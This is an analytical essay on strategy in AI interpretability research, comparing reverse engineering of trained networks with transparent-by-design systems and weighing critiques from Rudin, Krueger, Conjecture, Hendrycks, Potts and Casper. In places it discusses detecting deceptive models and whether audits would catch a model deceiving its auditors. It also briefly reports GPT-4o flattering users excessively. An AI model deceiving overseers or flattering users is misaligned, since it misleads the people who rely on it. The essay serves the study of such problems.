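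These comparisons are about detecting a signal, and a probe is a poor substitute for an explanation. Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, so they can't use it to find a danger that nobody has described. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar argument for attribution graphs. They expect that finding the right hypothesis about a model will often be harder than testing it, especially as models become more capable.

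But there is also evidence that autoencoders find the wrong features, which would undermine explanations too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. Real activations may differ from artificial data, and the Anthropic researchers tested their features by intervening in the original model. Still, the result supports the paper's conclusion that a good reconstruction does not guarantee meaningful features.

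### Should researchers still aim for a full explanation?

In December 2025, the DeepMind team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes how it had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that seem important for making advanced AI go well. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a real safety problem and have checkable results. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model, reading its chain of thought or training a probe, and designing new ones only if these fail. The team accepts that curiosity-driven research can be very effective, but advises researchers to limit the time they spend on it and to validate the findings on a proxy task.

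Neel Nanda, who leads the team, once believed in the ambitious goal and had reverse engineered the modular addition network in great detail before he changed his mind. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, describes a more modest hope. If researchers could pick up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, he says, that would help people muddle through, provided they also used other techniques. Taken literally, this would still miss 19 per cent of the model's uses of its concepts, and the other techniques would have to cover those.

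In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who built the weight-sparse transformers, defends the original goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He argues that knowing the mechanism can make it much easier to tell what a model is doing. For example, a probe for deception might respond both when a model is lying and when it is writing about a liar. A researcher who knew what the model was computing could tell these apart. With only the probe, they would need more tests and might not think of the right ones.

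The disagreement is partly about which mistakes are easier to correct. A team that works on proxy tasks soon learns whether a method works, but only on problems that someone already knows how to pose. For example, a method that detects harmful prompts may not help with a model that conceals its aims. A team that aims for full understanding might eventually handle that case, but it could spend years studying the wrong features without noticing.

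The J-lens is evidence for the pragmatic side, since it yields useful signals without a complete list of features. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that an older, simpler tool, the logit lens, captures much of the same structure, though less reliably. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix directly to the activations of an earlier layer. Gao argues that the ambitious goal is within reach because researchers are finding increasingly simple circuits that describe more faithfully what a network computes, and he includes his team's latest work on sparsity. The simplest circuits in that work come from networks that OpenAI trained to be readable, so it is better evidence for transparent design than for decoding the dense models that people use.

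## Is the choice a strategic mistake?

Nanda and Gao disagree about how much of a network researchers should try to understand. Other critics think the mistake came earlier, when most of the field decided to work on opaque networks at all. People tend to treat these critics' complaints as one, but each complaint calls for a different remedy. If researchers are studying the wrong kind of system, they should help build another kind. If trained networks are worth studying but too many people study them, some of those people should move to other work. And if the results make dangerous models look safe, moving people won't help much, because the problem is how developers and the public use the results.

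### Explaining a model or replacing it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to a common way of explaining a model that is too complicated or too secret to read. People train a second, simpler model to imitate its predictions, then present that model as the explanation. For high-stakes decisions, such as those in parole or medicine, Rudin wants people to use a model they can read from the start.

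Rudin's main worry is that an imitation can give the same answers as the original model for different reasons. American courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks this conclusion didn't follow, because COMPAS may have reflected race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

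Suppose a black box predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three previous offences, and that 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another have more than three. An imitation that uses only group membership will agree with the black box 80 per cent of the time, although the black box never receives that information. A judge who read the imitation would wrongly conclude that the black box uses group membership.

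Mechanistic interpretability has an answer to this, because its explanations make claims about the inside of a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

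where sᵢ is what the explanation implies the activations should be and xᵢ is what they are. A program that adds two numbers and subtracts 113 when necessary is behaviourally faithful to the network that learned modular addition, since both get the answers right. It isn't explanatorily faithful, because it contains nothing like the circles that Nanda and colleagues found.

Researchers can also intervene. In the example with the two groups, changing a person's group while keeping the number of offences the same would change the imitation's answer but not the black box's. Reverse engineers make similar changes to activations inside a network.

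But this reply describes the field's aim, which its tools often fail to meet. The transcoder Anthropic used to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku imitates the model's feedforward layers, and it needed corrections to reproduce the model's output. Rudin's objection applies to any graph drawn from the transcoder until someone confirms the graph's steps in the original model.

Rudin also argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, since programmers want both a program's source code and its binary even though the two compute the same thing. She allows that a model with such an explanation would count as interpretable. Complete reverse engineering would therefore meet her standard, but it is unclear whether anyone can achieve it for a large network.

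### What three rules can replace

Rudin's evidence that people can do without black boxes comes largely from tabular data whose columns people already understand, such as age and number of previous offences. Using arrest data from Broward County, Florida, the CORELS algorithm produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool.

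CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule is kept only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but the algorithm can rule out most without trying them, and it found the best list for this data in under a minute.

A short model also gives its users fewer chances to make mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. With three entries, it is about 3 per cent.

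Readability can also improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on any fixed set of data. The larger gains came from reading a model's results, noticing errors in the data, and correcting them. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse.

None of this carries over easily to language models, because they have to work out from raw text which properties matter. No one has a short list of rules that can write Python, and OpenAI's sparse models needed much more compute to do it with readable internals. Rudin mentions computer vision, where designers have added some kinds of readability without losing accuracy, but she acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define there.

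She proposes a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one may deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. The rule would currently forbid very little if applied to general-purpose language models. It would matter more to a hospital that used a language model to turn a dozen test results into a risk score, since an interpretable model might do that just as well.

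Rudin's weaker proposal might be more useful for language models. It would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Developers would then have to find out how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by using a transparent model, which few of them have tried to do. Rudin thinks the belief in a trade-off has itself discouraged people from trying. She reproduces a diagram from DARPA, an American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain but has no units and no data behind it.

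### A car and an elephant

The computer scientist David Krueger makes a similar case for the advanced AI systems that worry safety researchers. He imagines someone who wants safe transport and has a broken-down car and a healthy elephant. They can replace the car's bad parts, or they can study the elephant until they know how to make it predictable. Krueger compares reverse engineering a trained network to studying the elephant. Repairing the car stands for assembling systems from parts that people understand, such as modules with fixed jobs and explicit models of probability, and checking those systems with formal methods. The AI researcher Stuart Russell favours this approach. Krueger finds it bizarre that people in AI safety are so excited about interpretability and so dismissive of Russell.

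The analogy rests on a dilemma. If simple principles underlie intelligent behaviour, engineers could build them into a system deliberately, and Krueger sees no reason why extracting them from a trained network should be easier. If no such principles exist, reverse engineering won't produce an account that people can use to make the network safe. He calls the argument hand-wavy and accepts that interpretability belongs in a portfolio of approaches, so he is criticising the field's priorities more than its existence.

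The best reply is that people may be able to recognise a mechanism they couldn't have designed. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a single multiplication, but finding the two factors of 8,051 takes longer. Training might likewise produce millions of pieces that people can understand one at a time, even if no engineer could have worked out which pieces to make and how to connect them.

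Krueger answers that training produces a working network without revealing its mechanism, so researchers still have to find the mechanism and recognize a correct account of it. His concern is justified, because sparse autoencoders can reconstruct activations well from the wrong directions.

The analogy assumes that his car needs only a few repairs, but nobody has built a system from understood parts that approaches the general ability of a language model. Some of his readers think people have to study the elephant to learn the mechanics they would need for a car. A program's symbol for "person", for example, is useful only if something reliably connects it to actual people. In a system that combines logic with neural networks, a network makes that connection, so someone still has to do interpretability to find out what the network is responding to.

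People also disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. Krueger suspects that to learn whether a model is lying, someone must know even how it chooses between "is" and "was". He is probably wrong if the goal is a useful warning, as probes and the J-lens show, but he has a stronger case if the goal is a guarantee.

### Would clean code be enough?

One commenter on Krueger's argument compared a trained network to a program by an amateur who kept adjusting it until it passed every test. Engineers who prove programs safe write them so that a proof will be possible. They don't start from code like the amateur's, and they have little interest in deciphering it.

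This is good advice when engineers can state exactly what they want to prove, such as that a program never reads memory outside a certain range. Nobody can state "never deceives the user" as exactly, so engineers couldn't prove it about a cleanly built AI system either.

Readable code can also surprise the people who wrote it. In 2014, engineers discovered Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read private data from servers running OpenSSL, a popular encryption library. The bug had gone unnoticed for about two years, even though anyone could inspect the source code. A large AI system built from documented modules would need similar analysis after its designers had finished. The analysts would have an advantage over those studying a trained network, though, because they could check each module against a written description of what it was supposed to do.

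Another of Krueger's objections applies to both approaches. An advanced system may write notes for itself, run programs and call on other AI systems, much as people use paper to extend their memory. Someone who understood every weight in the model would then understand only part of what produces the system's behaviour, even if the model had been designed to be transparent.

### An attempt to build bounded systems

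*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a plan from the AI company Conjecture, proposes designing systems that reason in roughly human steps and are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". These systems would reproduce the logic of human thinking, using neural networks or ordinary code, without simulating a brain.

Conjecture used "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why. It accepted that a useful system would contain some, but wanted designers to minimise it and keep track of where it was. The programming language Rust similarly prevents unsafe uses of memory except in sections the programmer has marked "unsafe", so a reviewer knows where to look. The company also hoped to keep its systems within roughly human abilities, because people have long experience of what humans can do and have built their laws around it.

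People may not need to understand every component if they can limit what it does. A component that can only answer "approve", "reject" or "ask a person" may answer badly, but it can't write malicious software, however opaque it is. Such limits would give some protection that neither a sparse network nor an attribution graph provides.

Conjecture admitted that its approach would be a slower path to human-level AI. It compared its approach to Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov, and the faster path to AlphaZero, which was far stronger and needed much less specialised human work. Conjecture thus conceded much of the bitter lesson, so its plan needed either a lot of time or some way to restrain faster competitors.

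Conjecture also kept most of the technical details to itself, because it thought other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* points out that outsiders would then have to trust that the system was safe, just as they do with a black box. It adds that news of a successful new architecture might lead others to copy it with less caution. One reader of *Cognitive Emulation* complained that the work would have an impact only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful, since other researchers couldn't add pieces of it to their own systems. Another liked it for being so different, given how little anyone knows about making AI safe.

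The later version sounds more ordinary. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* recommends training language models for specific, predictable tasks, using them sparingly as components, and automating real workflows. A copy of Conjecture's research list on Longterm Wiki includes a December 2024 roadmap for what the company had begun to call "Cognitive Software". Dividing work into steps may well limit the damage any one model can do. But a language model inside such a workflow is still a dense network that nobody can read, so this is more a way to contain opaque models than to replace them.

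### Are capable systems too complex to take apart?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that people can explain a capable AI in terms of mechanisms. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which meteorologists study without following every molecule of air, and the mind, which psychologists study without explaining each decision neuron by neuron. An advanced model takes up terabytes, while people want an explanation short enough to hold in their heads. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model.

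Rudin could accept that reasoning, because three rules made the large model unnecessary for predicting arrests. Hendrycks and Hiscott are thinking of harder problems, and they quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

Short explanations also tend to leave out rare cases, and accidents often happen in those cases. Suppose an explanation correctly describes a model's behaviour on 99.9 per cent of requests. If the model handles 10 million requests a day, the explanation is wrong about 10,000 of them, and an attacker will look for such requests.

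This is a serious argument against reverse engineering, but it also applies to transparent design. If a capable model needs a great many rules and exceptions, a designer can organize them but still has to include them. At one minute per weight, a person working full-time would need about 83 years to read a sparse model with 10 million nonzero weights, and more than 8,000 years to read one with a billion. Even if each weight were clear, people would still need AI systems to do most of the reading, and some reason to trust what those systems reported.

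The comparison with weather doesn't quite support giving up on mechanisms. Forecasters ignore individual molecules, but their computer models calculate how air moves, using physical laws for quantities such as temperature and pressure. Scientists found a level of description at which the mechanism became manageable. Features and circuits are an attempt to find such a level in neural networks. They may be the wrong one, but the complexity of networks isn't enough to show that.

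Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is also much weaker against partial explanations, because an engineer can explain why a car's brakes failed without describing the radio.

### A poor track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their argument with several disappointing results. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that one such method produced nearly the same maps after researchers randomized layers of the network. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. The components the team found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

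Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should receive fewer resources. Their list is somewhat unfair because it includes saliency maps, which show which parts of an input most affect a network's output and were never mainly meant to recover its algorithm. They also wrote in 2025, before the J-lens experiments on Claude. Still, the BERT and Chinchilla cases show the risk of labeling a component from a narrow set of examples.

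Hendrycks and Hiscott favor a top-down alternative called representation engineering. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that accompany a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. They do this in dense networks that are already trained. So if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, interpretability researchers should change their methods but have no reason to change the kind of network they study.

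Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, answers several of these doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), which he wrote for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. He points out that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks ought to be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Nobody built the algorithm that training found, but a researcher who can repeat an experiment exactly has a large advantage over a biologist.

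Potts also denies that the bitter lesson counts against interpretability. He gives the example of early transformers, which gave each position in a text its own code to keep track of word order. Researchers who studied what models did with these codes identified their limits and found better schemes, which helped later models handle much longer texts. Nobody had to build human concepts into the network, and more computation alone would not have solved the problem. But this is interpretability in a broad sense, and it is very different from reverse engineering a circuit.

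Potts thinks interpretability can help with safety in the long run, but he concedes that he does not yet have a success story to point to. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible.

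### An engineer's complaints

Stephen Casper, who has published interpretability research, asks for the same thing that Potts could not supply. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of forum posts begun in 2023, he asks why a field that is supposed to make AI safe has produced so few tools that engineers use.

Casper gives part of his answer in *EIS V*, the fifth post. To reverse engineer a network, researchers have to propose a program it might be running and then test the proposal. Casper thinks testing is the easier part. Proposing the program resembles program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program that meets a given description. Researchers had worked on program synthesis for decades without getting it to scale. They had trouble even translating automatically between Python and Java, both of which people can read.

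He thought interpretability researchers had avoided the difficulty by choosing tasks so simple that a person could guess the program. But nobody needs a neural network for a task if a person can easily write the program. He concluded that the field's best hope was to automate the guessing.

One commenter objected that toy problems have led to useful theories in many sciences. Casper replied that toy work should at some point lead to competitive engineering, and that he had seen no clear trend toward this in six years of research on circuits. His pessimism about automation is less convincing now. Language models have become much better at writing and translating code since 2023, so they may also become good at proposing programs to explain a network. Researchers would still have to test those proposals, since many could be wrong.

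Casper also warns about circuits that researchers find by deleting everything a task doesn't seem to need. In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues got networks with random weights to perform tasks just by removing some of the weights. To see how this can work, suppose a neuron has ten random weights between −1 and 1, all on the same signal, and the task requires the weights it keeps to add up to 1. There are 1,023 ways to keep at least one weight, and the totals will typically lie between about −2.5 and 2.5, so one of them will probably be very close to 1. Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, and it can create a mechanism that the full network did not use.

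This problem affects transparent design as much as reverse engineering, because OpenAI's researchers also found their sparse circuits by switching off nodes. They addressed it well for nested lists by using the circuit to predict mistakes that the full model then made. Casper wants much more evidence of that sort, including tests of whether a tool helps people control a model or replace part of it with something simpler.

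Casper is harsher about the safety community's isolation. Anthropic's researchers wrote about superposition and polysemantic neurons, but other researchers had been studying much the same thing under the name "entanglement" since at least 2012. Elhage and colleagues made neurons compete with one another in SoLU, a decade after AlexNet used a form of competition between neurons. New names make it easier to repeat old experiments and miss known solutions, though they don't make the work wrong. Casper also thinks the safety community should do more work on networks that are interpretable by design, without abandoning reverse engineering.

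### When an explanation reassures too much

In May 2024, Casper made ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would achieve. In *EIS XIII* (2024), he calls its experiments brilliant but says the paper fell short of his expectations. He had begun to suspect that practical safety work explained Anthropic's approach less well than "safety washing", critics' term for research that makes a company look responsible without making its products much safer.

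*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* raises related doubts. It describes most interpretability as after-the-fact explanation with little predictive power, and questions whether the field's tools would catch a model that was trying to deceive its auditors. People who overrate these tools may become less careful, which is especially bad in a field meant to find subtle failures.

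Adding a weak test can cause a developer to miss more dangerous models, even if the test never raises a false alarm. Suppose a developer's behavioural tests catch 80 per cent of dangerous models, and an interpretability audit catches a quarter of the rest. Together they miss 15 per cent instead of 20. But suppose the audit makes the developer feel safe enough to cut back on behavioural tests, which then catch only 70 per cent. Together they now miss 0.30 × 0.75, or 22.5 per cent, which is more than the original behavioural tests missed without the audit.

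The charge therefore depends on what developers do with the results. Anthropic's researchers have been fairly open about the limits of attribution graphs, so a careful reader of their papers would not feel very reassured, though an executive or politician who sees only the headline might. Casper's suspicion about motives is also hard to test, because a company that sincerely hoped for a breakthrough would publish much the same papers as one that wanted good publicity. He seems to have seen some progress since, because a later post in his series is titled "A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability".

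Designing for transparency doesn't remove the danger of trusting a misleading explanation, and could increase it. Guide Labs' *Interpretable Intelligence* dismisses post-hoc interpretability as "reading tea leaves", but the company has a commercial interest in the alternative. Its own researchers acknowledge that a concept with a harmless name in its Steerling-8B model might carry other information. People who have heard that a model is interpretable by design may be less inclined to check its explanations than if they knew the model was opaque and the explanations approximate.

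### Dividing the researchers

Most of these critics want fewer people to do reverse engineering, but few want it abandoned. Someone can consistently believe that reverse engineering is the better approach and that too many people do it.

Suppose 50 researchers divide themselves between reverse engineering and transparent design, and the value of each approach grows with the square root of the number of people working on it. The first few recruits then contribute more than later ones. Someone who thinks reverse engineering is twice as promising would want to maximise

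2√x + √(50 − x)

where x is the number of reverse engineers. The best choice is 40 reverse engineers and 10 designers, which gives a value of 15.8. If all 50 do reverse engineering, the value is 14.1. Even an equal split does better than that, with a value of 15.

The square root is an assumption, and it may overstate what small teams can achieve. If transparent design produces nothing useful until someone pays for a large training run, ten designers without that money might achieve very little. Reverse engineering needs much less money, so the actual division of labour partly reflects what researchers can afford.

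The safety community could also defend its specialisation by arguing that plenty of other researchers are trying other approaches. *EIS V* mentions a survey of research on the insides of neural networks in which only 1 of 21 subsections was about circuits, and only 4 relied heavily on work from AI safety. But much of the wider work on readable models concerns problems like Rudin's, with tables of data and a single decision to make, so a safety researcher can't assume that someone else is building a readable language model.

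According to Wiblin, Nanda went from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" in mechanistic interpretability to a "high chance of medium big deal". Researchers who hope for a complete explanation might reasonably put many people on one risky project, but if they expect a moderately useful tool, they should compare it with others, including behavioural tests and designs that make a model slightly easier to read.

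### If there is little time

The best division of effort also depends on how soon dangerous AI might arrive. If it is two years away, a sparse model with a hundredfold compute penalty won't catch up, since even a developer with the largest budget would be about three years behind. Conjecture's slower path would be further behind still, and full reverse engineering is no more likely to be ready. Short timelines therefore favour work that people can apply to the dense models then in use over both ambitious programmes. Such work includes probes, the J-lens and perhaps a change that takes little extra compute, like sparse attention.

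With fifteen years, designers would have time to learn from several generations of models, and hardware might improve enough to offset much of the penalty. Reverse engineers would benefit too, but they would face a greater risk of some of their tools becoming obsolete because developers abandon the transformer. Casper doesn't worry much about this, because some methods work on any architecture and others have close equivalents.

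Someone who doesn't know which case applies could follow Potts's approach. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. The same reasoning supports some investment in transparent design. A government or a group of developers might slow AI development at short notice, and the extra years would be more useful if someone had already started work on a transparent alternative.
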